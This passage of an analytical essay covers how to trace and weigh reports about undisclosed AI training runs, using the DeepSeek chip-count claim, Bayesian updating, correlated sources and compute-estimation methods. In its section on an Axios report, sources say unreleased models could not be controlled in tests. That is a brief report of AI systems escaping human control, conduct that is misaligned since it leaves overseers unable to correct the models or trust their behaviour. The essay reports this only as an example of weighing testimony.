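A claim about the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows similar problems in public reporting on AI. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China to comply with successive US export rules, which barred sales of the H100 to Chinese buyers.

In November 2024 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, posted on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. In late January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", and added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview on 27 January.

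McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported both remarks that day, and Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025) repeated them two days later. Both articles relied on one sentence from Wang for the claim, since Musk had added no information and the outlets were quoting the same exchange. A reader might still have counted two executives and two news outlets in support of it. Sherwood News warned that most of the suspicion appeared to be speculation and that there was no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s.

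Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* on 31 January that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Their estimate included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They also mentioned orders for many more H20s, which presumably make up the remaining 30,000 or so.

The change of name matters because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and could still buy H20s in January 2025. By SemiAnalysis's figures, most of the stock could therefore have been legal, and only the 10,000 or so H100s would need explaining, compared with all 50,000 chips in Wang's version.

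Wang named no source for his figure, and its origin has not been established. Patel's post is an obvious candidate, because it gave the same number two months earlier, and someone could easily say "H100" when they meant "Hopper". But Wang might have heard the figure from somebody else in the industry. SemiAnalysis's evidence is also unclear, since its article presents the total as a belief and refers readers to a separate model for the details. Even if Wang had another informant, that person and SemiAnalysis might have relied on the same source.

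Such claims can seem firmer than they are when officials repeat them. In April 2025, the US House committee on competition with China stated in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the company "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips currently restricted from export to China. The word "reportedly" indicates that the committee was passing on other people's information, so its statement isn't a new count. DeepSeek may also have bought some of those chips before the restrictions covered them, since the committee described them only as "currently" restricted.

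#### A stock is not a run

Commentators often set the 50,000 figure against DeepSeek's own account of training its V3 model, as if one of them had to be false. DeepSeek declared 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Dividing one by the other gives about 1,360 hours, or just under 57 days:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

A company with 50,000 chips would have had about 68 million chip-hours available over the same period, so the declared run would have used only about 4 per cent of them. Both figures could be true, because 50,000 is the number of chips a company can use and 2.788 million is the number of chip-hours one run used. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

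This doesn't prove that either figure is right. The accounts also conflict over the type of chip. McKenna reports that DeepSeek claimed it had access only to H800s and the older A100s, which can't be true if it also had H100s. None of these figures is evidence for or against the later claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

### Two dozen witnesses and one newsroom

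Many witnesses can still share one origin. Mills based her November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models on more than two dozen people, whom she described as familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of them worked outside the two companies.

Colleagues at one laboratory have probably attended the same meetings and read the same test results. If a few researchers ran a test badly and presented the results to everyone else, a dozen people could sincerely repeat the same mistake. Agreement between people at different companies is more informative because each company trains and tests its own models. But researchers at different companies also read the same public warnings, and those worried about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter. All the reports also reached the public through one newsroom, which chose whom to call and what to quote.

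The number of witnesses matters more for some claims than for others. Accounts from two dozen people are strong evidence that the companies were debating whether to release these models, since anyone who took part knows that the debate happened. The same accounts are weaker evidence that nobody could control the models in tests, because many of the two dozen may have learned this from colleagues.

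Other outlets soon repeated the story. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), from Brazil, and Business Today, from India, both credited Axios, so the copying is easy to see. Exame attributed a central claim to employees of the two companies without saying that some of the sources were outsiders. But it also drew on an OpenAI document from the previous week that described pauses in internal training. An analyst should therefore separate what such an article repeats from what it adds, rather than discard all of it.

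### How to trace a claim

An analyst can trace most public claims in an hour or two with the following steps:

1. **Find the earliest publication.** Convert all times to one time zone first. Axios published its story at 10:45 UTC and Exame's page shows 08:49, but that is presumably Brazilian time, which would make it 11:49 UTC. The earliest publication may still not be the origin, as the Niger papers showed by surfacing a year after the reports derived from them.

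2. **Write down who is said to know, and how.** "Familiar with the internal debates" describes knowledge of a discussion, and "my understanding is" could mean almost anything. If an article doesn't explain how the person knows, write "not stated" and don't guess.

3. **Compare distinctive wording, numbers and errors.** Two people can discover the same fact separately, but they are much less likely to make the same unusual mistake. Sherwood News gives DeepSeek's chip-hours as 2.78 million, although 2.788 rounds to 2.79. A later article with 2.78 probably took it from Sherwood News or another outlet that dropped the last digit. A round number such as 50,000 is a weaker clue, because separate estimates could easily both end up there.

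4. **Draw the chain from the origin to each report.** Each link should show who passed the claim to whom and what changed on the way.

5. **Mark the links that remain unknown.** A missing credit is not evidence of independence, and a similar number is not proof of copying.

For the 50,000-chip claim, the links look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown informant or data → SemiAnalysis | SemiAnalysis states its total as a belief | Unknown |
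| SemiAnalysis → Wang | Same number, and Patel posted first; Wang names no source | Possible |
| Wang → Musk | Musk replied to a clip of Wang | Established |
| Wang and Musk → McKenna and Sherwood News | Both outlets quote the exchange | Established |

A direct question can sometimes settle an unknown link. An analyst could ask a reporter whether their source had first-hand access, without asking for a name, or ask another analyst which dataset they used. In the Niger case, the US Navy circulated a report in November 2002 of uranium in a warehouse in Benin. The report included the telephone number of a businessman who was willing to talk, but the Senate committee found that nobody had called him.

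If a link stays unknown, the analyst should make the judgement twice, once assuming the reports share an origin and once assuming they don't. If the conclusion is the same both times, the missing link doesn't matter much. If it changes, the analyst should explain which link it depends on. For the 50,000 chips, treating Wang and SemiAnalysis as separate sources would strengthen the case for a large stock but would not show that the chips were all H100s, because SemiAnalysis explicitly rejected that claim.

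## How much should an additional report change the estimate?

A second report should change an analyst's estimate a lot if its source is independent of the first, but barely if both reports have the same origin. Usually the analyst can't be sure which is true. They can still use probability theory to work out how much to change the estimate, and the change is smaller than most people would guess.

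### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability the analyst gave the claim before the report appeared. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

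new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has an undisclosed run under way. A newspaper that covers the company would report such a run with probability 0.60 if it existed, and would wrongly report one with probability 0.15 if it didn't. The newspaper then reports a run. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or 31 per cent. The claim is still more likely false than true because it was so unlikely to begin with.

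*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper about AI-generated research results, argues that the value of evidence depends mostly on the probability of seeing it when the claim is false. Judging a source therefore requires an estimate of how often it reports runs that did not happen, as well as how well it detects real ones. In the newspaper example, halving the probability of a false report to 0.075 would raise the result from 31 to 47 per cent, while never missing a real run would raise it to only 43 per cent.

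The philosopher Aviezer Tucker makes a related criticism of the Admiralty Code in *From Unreliable Sources*. He interprets the letter as the probability of the report if the claim is true, and the digit as the prior probability of the claim. The Code doesn't combine these two values, and it doesn't include the overall probability of the report, whether or not the claim is true. An analyst needs that third number to turn a rating such as B3 into a probability that the claim is true.

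### When ratios multiply

Suppose a second newspaper with the same record also reports the run. If the two reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9. The probability is then 16/25, or 64 per cent.

This is valid only if the reports are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose each newspaper finds out about real runs through its own contacts, but false reports all come from rumors that reach both newsrooms, so that both print the story or neither does. The probability of two reports is then 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 if the run exists and 0.15 if it doesn't. The ratio is only 2.4, which gives an estimate of 21 per cent, lower than for one report. The second report is slight evidence that the story is a rumor, because rumors that are printed always appear in both newspapers, while real runs often appear in only one.

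The general method is to ask how much more likely the second report would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given that the first report had appeared. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) uses this likelihood ratio to show that a guru's blind followers add nothing to his opinion. They would agree with him whether or not he was right, so their agreement has a ratio of 1. The ratio is also 1 when agreement is only occasional, as with a newspaper that picks up 40 per cent of a rival's stories regardless of whether they are true.

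Goldman describes two ways another person's agreement can add evidence. They may have learned of the fact separately, as a second eyewitness would. Or they may have heard it from the first person but checked it in a way that could have exposed a mistake. For example, if a newspaper repeats 80 per cent of its rival's true stories but only 40 per cent of the false ones, its report has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability from 31 to 47 per cent. So a story that credits another outlet can still add evidence if the reporter made calls to check it before publishing.

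### A second report that may be a copy

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know how the second newspaper works. There is a 70 per cent chance that it simply reprints whatever the first one publishes, and a 30 per cent chance that it has its own source and is as accurate as before. Once the first report is out, the probability of a second is:

- if the run exists, 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88
- if it doesn't, 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.745

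The ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.745, or about 1.18. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 9 by 1.18 gives about 0.525, which is a probability of 34 per cent. The second report adds less than 4 percentage points, even though there was a 30 per cent chance that it was independent.

The second report is itself evidence of copying. A newspaper that reprints everything was certain to publish, while one with its own source had only about a 29 per cent chance of doing so, given that the run was still probably not real. After the second report appears, the chance that it is a copy therefore rises from 70 to 89 per cent. Weighting the single-report result of 31 per cent and the two-report result of 64 per cent by 89 and 11 gives 34 per cent again. Many people would expect a larger effect. They might keep the original weights of 70 and 30, which give 41 per cent.

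The answer of 41 would be correct if the analyst had made the 70 per cent estimate of copying after seeing the second report, for example by comparing the two texts. Analysts should therefore note whether their estimate of copying already accounts for the fact that the report appeared.

Even a small chance of copying lowers the result considerably. With the other inputs unchanged, a 10 per cent chance reduces it from 64 to 55 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance reduces it to 44. Beyond that, the result falls more slowly, to 38 per cent at a 50 per cent chance and back to 31 if copying is certain.

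### How many sources is a group of estimates worth?

When the reports are numbers, such as estimates of a run's compute, averaging them improves accuracy less if they are dependent. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources gives the same precision as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

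In the simplest case, n unbiased sources are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Let σ² be the variance of each source's error, which is the average squared error.

1. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². The first term comes from each source alone and the other from the pairs.
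2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average: σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n.
3. The average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ² ÷ m.
4. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with r = 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of such sources is worth more than 2 independent ones. Half the variance of each source's error is common to the whole group, and averaging reduces only the other half.

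| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose that a typical estimate of a run's compute is wrong by a factor of two. If ten estimates had independent errors, their average on a logarithmic scale would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.25. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 1.67, and even a thousand such estimates would reduce it only to 1.63. Adding one estimate with unrelated errors to the ten would help much more. The ten correlated estimates are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and the addition would raise that to 2.8 if the analyst gave the new estimate the extra weight it deserved.

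The formula depends on its assumptions. If one source has read the invoice for the chips and the other nine are guessing, the analyst should use the invoice rather than average all ten reports.

#### What is a realistic correlation?

Nobody has published a correlation for estimates of undisclosed runs, so analysts have to borrow from other fields. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations between experts' judgements, including 0.60 among staff at *Time* magazine forecasting its page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Where these figures compare the experts' answers and not their errors, they are probably too high to use as r, since good experts agree partly because they are right.

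Asking many AI models for an estimate doesn't avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on order-of-magnitude questions, which are similar to guessing a run's compute. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. With a correlation of 0.65, the formula gives 15 equally accurate models the same weight as about 1.5 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, so mixing developers may not help much.

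Panels of AI judges do somewhat better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The measured values for smaller panels followed the formula closely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 on one test, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

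Experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) suggest that people can estimate correlations a little better if they know the subject, and that averaging the answers from several methods can help. For compute estimates, an analyst could list the inputs that two calculations share and check whether past estimates by the same people erred in the same direction.

#### Two readings of one document

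A later report can add information even if it shares an origin with an earlier one. If two reporters read the same leaked document, the second reading guards against a misreading by the first, but it can't reveal that the document is false. Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that there is a limit to how much information further readings of one source can add, and that this limit is lower if the readers tend to make the same mistakes.

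Bara tested this with an AI model that extracted figures from invented documents. A method that treated every report as independent gave a range for the true value. With one report from one document, the range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time. With 32 reports from the same document, it did so only 26 per cent of the time, because the range kept shrinking around the same error. The problem disappeared when Bara held the number of reports constant and increased the number of separate documents to 16.

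### Can unreliable sources be convincing together?

Dependence between reports reduces how much an additional one should change the estimate. Tucker argues that when sources are independent, their agreement can be stronger evidence than it seems, even if each source is poor. A single source can only transmit information, and each retelling loses some of it, whereas several independent sources can together produce a conclusion more reliable than any one of them.

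His example is a seven-digit code. An informant says he can't remember it and, when pressed, blurts out a number he doesn't believe is right. A second informant, who has had no contact with the first, then blurts out the same number. The probability of a match by chance is one in ten million. If the analyst can rule out other explanations, such as both men having thought of a well-known taxi company's telephone number, the code is almost certainly right.

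Tucker says that the informants' reliability matters little here, but it can't be zero. If both were certain to be guessing at random, their agreement would be a coincidence and no evidence about the code. If each instead has a 1 per cent chance of really remembering the code, one informant's answer has about a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a matching pair has a 99.9 per cent chance. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that both would name the same familiar wrong number, the matching pair's chance of being right falls to 9 per cent. Agreement between very unreliable sources can therefore be strong evidence, but only if the sources are almost independent.

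#### Specific claims and yes-or-no claims

Agreement on a seven-digit number is impressive because there are so many ways to disagree. Tucker accepts that it shows much less when the answer is yes or no. He calculates that it would take seven independent sources to bring the chance of random agreement below 1 per cent. (By the method he uses for the code it would take eight, since the first answer has nothing to match.)

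This matters for training runs because the most basic claim, that a run exists, is a yes-or-no one. Chip counts fall between a yes-or-no claim and the code. Suppose a source has a 30 per cent chance of knowing the number of chips and otherwise picks one of ten plausible round figures at random. One such source would be right 37 per cent of the time. If two independent sources gave the same figure, it would be right 76 per cent of the time. That is a useful gain, but far from the near-certainty in the code example. If two sources really did give an exact figure like 2,048 independently, that would be much stronger evidence.

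Dependence also makes it much more likely that every source is wrong about a yes-or-no claim. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they will all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In the simulation, this happened about once in 2,000 questions with a modest correlation of 0.2, and about once in 70 with a correlation of 0.5.

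When a report comes from a single source, more detail should make it less believable, because a more specific story has a lower prior and so needs more support. Detail usually has the opposite effect. Tucker thinks intelligence services believed Curveball partly because his account of mobile laboratories was so elaborate, and that an independent second witness would have made the account nearly certain. He writes that there was no such witness. Three other people had in fact supplied reports, but all three proved to be doubtful sources.

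#### What agreement reveals about the sources

Tucker draws on the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who have studied when testimony that fits together makes its content more probable. By his account, they also allow an analyst to trust sources more because the sources agree. Tucker sides instead with another philosopher, Erik Olsson, who rejected this inference because one witness's reliability doesn't depend on another's. Tucker adds that adversaries exploit the inference by arranging for several bad sources to back each other up.

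Tucker's own example counts against his argument. Before the informants spoke, each had a 1 per cent chance of remembering the code. After they independently gave the same number, the chance that both had remembered it was about 99.9 per cent. Neither man's memory affects the other's, but the analyst has learned something about both. Tucker's warning is sound where a hostile service may have coordinated the sources. In that case the mistake is assuming that the sources are independent. If they were, the inference about their reliability would be valid.

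Reports can also cohere without making the same claim. A report that a company has signed a large power contract fits well with a report that it has taken delivery of thousands of chips. Both are likely if the company is planning a big run, but also if it needs more capacity to serve customers. Bovens and Hartmann rejected the idea that coherence is simply a matter of how strongly the contents of reports are statistically associated, and this example suggests one reason for caution. How much the reports should change the estimate depends on how likely they would be, taken together, if there were no run.

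Tucker defines sources as independent if no information passed between them. He objects to the conditional definition, which is used for multiplying ratios, because one witness's decision to talk may prompt another to talk, even if neither knows what the other said. This is a good reason to keep using such witnesses. But under Tucker's definition, a company's rivals would count as independent if they separately made the same false accusation because it suited them. He handles this in another step, by asking how likely people with such interests were to say the same thing anyway. The conditional definition accounts for those interests from the start, so it is safer for calculations.

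### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

**Independence is seldom certain.** The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent unless they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that this is a bad default because a third expert or group often influences two people in the same field, even if neither influences the other. Goldman is surely right about reports on AI companies, since so many of them come from the same few newsrooms, filings and groups of insiders.

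Reading the reports more closely may not settle whether they are independent. Bara proves that no method can generally tell copies from independent reports by their content alone, since the same texts could have arisen either way. In his experiments, the output of a program that grouped similar reports changed greatly when the reports presented the information differently, but hardly at all when the number of underlying sources changed fourfold. A shared mistake is still a useful clue that reports have a common source, but different wording is very weak evidence that they don't.

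**Likelihood ratios are subjective.** No table lists how often a newspaper reports runs that don't exist, so two careful analysts could choose 0.06 and 0.30. Tucker responds that precision is unnecessary when the competing explanations are far enough apart, as they are for the seven-digit code. This doesn't hold for most reports of a run's existence, because plausible inputs can put the answer above or below 50 per cent. But an analyst who doesn't write down a ratio still has to weigh the report, and a written figure at least lets a colleague see where they disagree.

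**Outlets publish claims more often than denials**, because it usually isn't news that insiders know of no secret training run. Suppose a reporter calls five independent insiders who are each as accurate as the newspaper in the earlier example. Two say there is a run and three say there isn't. If the article quotes only the first two, a reader would estimate a 64 per cent chance of a run. Each denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or 0.47, so a reader who knew about all five calls would estimate 16 per cent.

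The analyst's own reading habits can have a similar effect. Kamitani and Shirakawa explain that reporting only the best of many attempts makes a convincing result more likely even when the claim is false. The same arithmetic applies to an alert that picks up any mention of a run in ten newspapers. If each has an independent 15 per cent chance of printing a false report, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one will. Knowing only that the alert went off should raise the analyst's estimate from 10 to just 12 per cent. (The silence of the other newspapers is evidence too, if they would have heard about a real run.)

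These objections rule out a single precise answer, but an analyst can still try a range of inputs to see which ones matter. The table below keeps the chance of reporting a real run at 0.60 and varies the other inputs.

| Prior | Chance of a false report | One report | Two reports, 70% chance of copying | Two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 17% | 20% | 46% |
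| 5% | 0.06 | 34% | 39% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 31% | 34% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 53% | 58% | 92% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 71% | 75% | 96% |

In these results, a second report that is probably a copy never adds more than about 5 percentage points, while an independent one adds between 8 and 50. Analysts who disagree about the prior can therefore still be fairly sure that a likely copy changes the estimate little.

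An analyst can also use the table to decide what to investigate next. In the middle case, where the prior is 10 per cent, proving that the newspapers had separate sources would raise the probability only from 20 to 31 per cent if they often print false reports. If they rarely do, it would raise the probability from 58 to 92 per cent, and calling both reporters would be well worth it.

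## How is the size of a run estimated when its developer withholds the figures?

Reports about a training run rarely include its compute. They more often include a number of chips, a duration, a budget or a test score, which an analyst has to convert into FLOP. Epoch AI describes three methods, which start from the hardware and how long it ran, from the size of the model and its training data, or from the model's benchmark scores. It prefers to use model and data size when those figures are available, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips worked. It uses benchmark scores when it has little else.

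### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 2,500 V100 chips running for one day. Multiplying this by a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second per chip, a utilisation of 0.3 and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI had supplied only the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the use of 16-bit numbers.

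That last assumption matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single V100, Epoch AI thinks the unknown number format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The chip count is often the weakest input in a rumor. It may cover every chip a company owns, like DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 Hoppers, rather than only those used for the run, or a reporter may get the unit wrong. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* counts GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) in its headline, but the article itself refers to about 100,000 "server racks". Racks of the type it names hold 72 GPUs each, so a reader who took the article literally would overstate the hardware behind the model,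 GPT-6 Astra, by a factor of 72. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which confirms that the headline's unit is correct.

If nobody gives a chip count, analysts can sometimes estimate the size of a run from its cost or electricity use. Dividing a training budget by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours. Epoch AI used this method for the French model Mistral Large. It also used Anthropic's hint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

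Epoch AI estimates a site's electricity use by multiplying the power of each chip by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.08 to cover cooling and other loads in the building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. This is the most the site can support, and the training run may have used fewer.

### How uncertain inputs combine

Suppose a rumor describes a run of 60 to 120 days on 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. The analyst assumes 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5.

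| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Days | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 |

The result reaches the extremes in the bottom row only if all three inputs are at their limits in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so even if the analyst is 90 per cent sure of each input's range, those extremes are not necessarily a 90 per cent range for the result.

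The inputs multiply, so their logarithms add, and the natural logarithm of each ratio in the last column measures the width of that range. Assuming that each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine as follows:

- Independent errors: √(0.693² + 0.693² + 0.511²) = 1.105, and e^1.105 ≈ 3.0
- Errors that move together: 0.693 + 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.897, and e^1.897 ≈ 6.7

The midpoint is 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP whether the errors are independent or move together. If they are independent, the 90 per cent range runs from about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶, a factor of about 3. If they move together, the 90 per cent range is the full range in the table.

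It would be fair to assume that errors in the inputs are independent if the chip count came from shipping records, the dates from an employee and the utilisation from similar runs elsewhere. That assumption is much harder to defend when all three came from one leak. An informant who wants to impress a reporter will probably exaggerate both the number of chips and the length of the run, and one who has mistaken a whole research program for a single run will get every input wrong in the same direction.

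Errors can also offset each other. If the informant has seen a bill for the total chip-hours, uncertainty about the number of chips hardly matters, because more chips would mean fewer days. Only utilisation would remain uncertain, which would narrow the range to a factor of 1.7.

Even the lowest figure in the table is almost eight times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the analyst can conclude that the run exceeded the threshold without knowing how the errors are related. The analyst does need to know this to judge whether the run could plausibly have been as large as xAI's Grok-3, because 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls inside the wide range but outside the narrow one.

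### Parameters and tokens

The second method needs no information about hardware. To predict a token, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters (another name for its weights), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The estimate counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks, called experts, and use only a few of these for any one token.

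DeepSeek V4-Pro makes a good test, since its developer published both inputs. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The most common mistake with such models is to use the total number of parameters, which here would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much.

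The correct result is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold, but the formula is not accurate to within 3 per cent. It omits the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. It also omits computation that the developer discarded. DeepSeek reports rolling the model back to an earlier state when training became unstable, though it calls the overall overhead negligible.

The formula also omits post-training. After pretraining, DeepSeek used finetuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so the compute used for this counts towards it. Post-training compute equal to just over 3 per cent of pretraining compute would bring the total above the threshold. V4-Pro's total therefore probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, although the published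 figures alone put it slightly below.

DeepSeek could have misstated its token count more easily than its parameter count, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the number of tokens is known only from the company's own report. For a closed model, outsiders usually have neither figure.

### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI's procedure for estimating compute from scores has four steps:

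1. Collect scores on many benchmarks from models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of these values across all the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the procedure on models whose compute it already knew, hiding the known figures. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute. Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

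Those tests used models fairly similar to the ones behind the curves. The method assumes the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as those models did, so as algorithms improve, an old curve will overstate a newer model's compute. Epoch AI partly allowed for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, because that model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

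Post-training causes a bigger problem. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of thought, and the extra compute spent on each answer can raise their scores without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI excluded these models from the method.

The relationship between compute and performance is most dependable within one family of models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to predict how much better than GPT-4 GPT-4.5 should be with ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. But tmychow assumed the factor of ten, so the result is evidence that scaling still worked, not an estimate of GPT-4.5's size.

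### GPT-4, and how wide a range should be

Epoch AI assigns each estimate one of three confidence classes, each representing a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate whose only assumption is the utilisation normally counts as confident. One that relies on plausible guesses about hardware and duration is usually speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

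OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the usual figures for its training run, about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed. The A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips ran for 95 days at one-third utilisation, the hardware method gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

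#### Where the parameter count came from

The reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is also secondhand. In June 2023 George Hotz, a programmer who runs a small AI company, said on a podcast that the model consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same thing and that such information gets passed around. A month later SemiAnalysis published a total of about 1.8 trillion, but with sixteen parts, known as experts, of about 111 billion each.

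The totals nearly match, although the structures differ. One figure may have been circulating in two versions, or two informants may have described the same design differently. Nvidia later used a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in its presentations, which many people took as confirmation. Nvidia could have known the number as OpenAI's supplier, but it could also have taken it from the public reports. None of these statements came from OpenAI.

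#### The chance that GPT-4 exceeds the threshold

A confidence class can be converted into a probability if the error is lognormal, meaning it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In a bell curve, 90 per cent of the area lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a class with factor k has a standard deviation of ln k ÷ 1.645.

GPT-4's estimate, rounded to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is ln 2 = 0.693 above the threshold on this scale. The standard deviation for the "likely" class is 2.303 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40, so the threshold is 0.693 ÷ 1.40 = 0.495 standard deviations below the estimate. About 69 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point.

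| Class | 90 per cent range (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ | 85% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 69% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63% |

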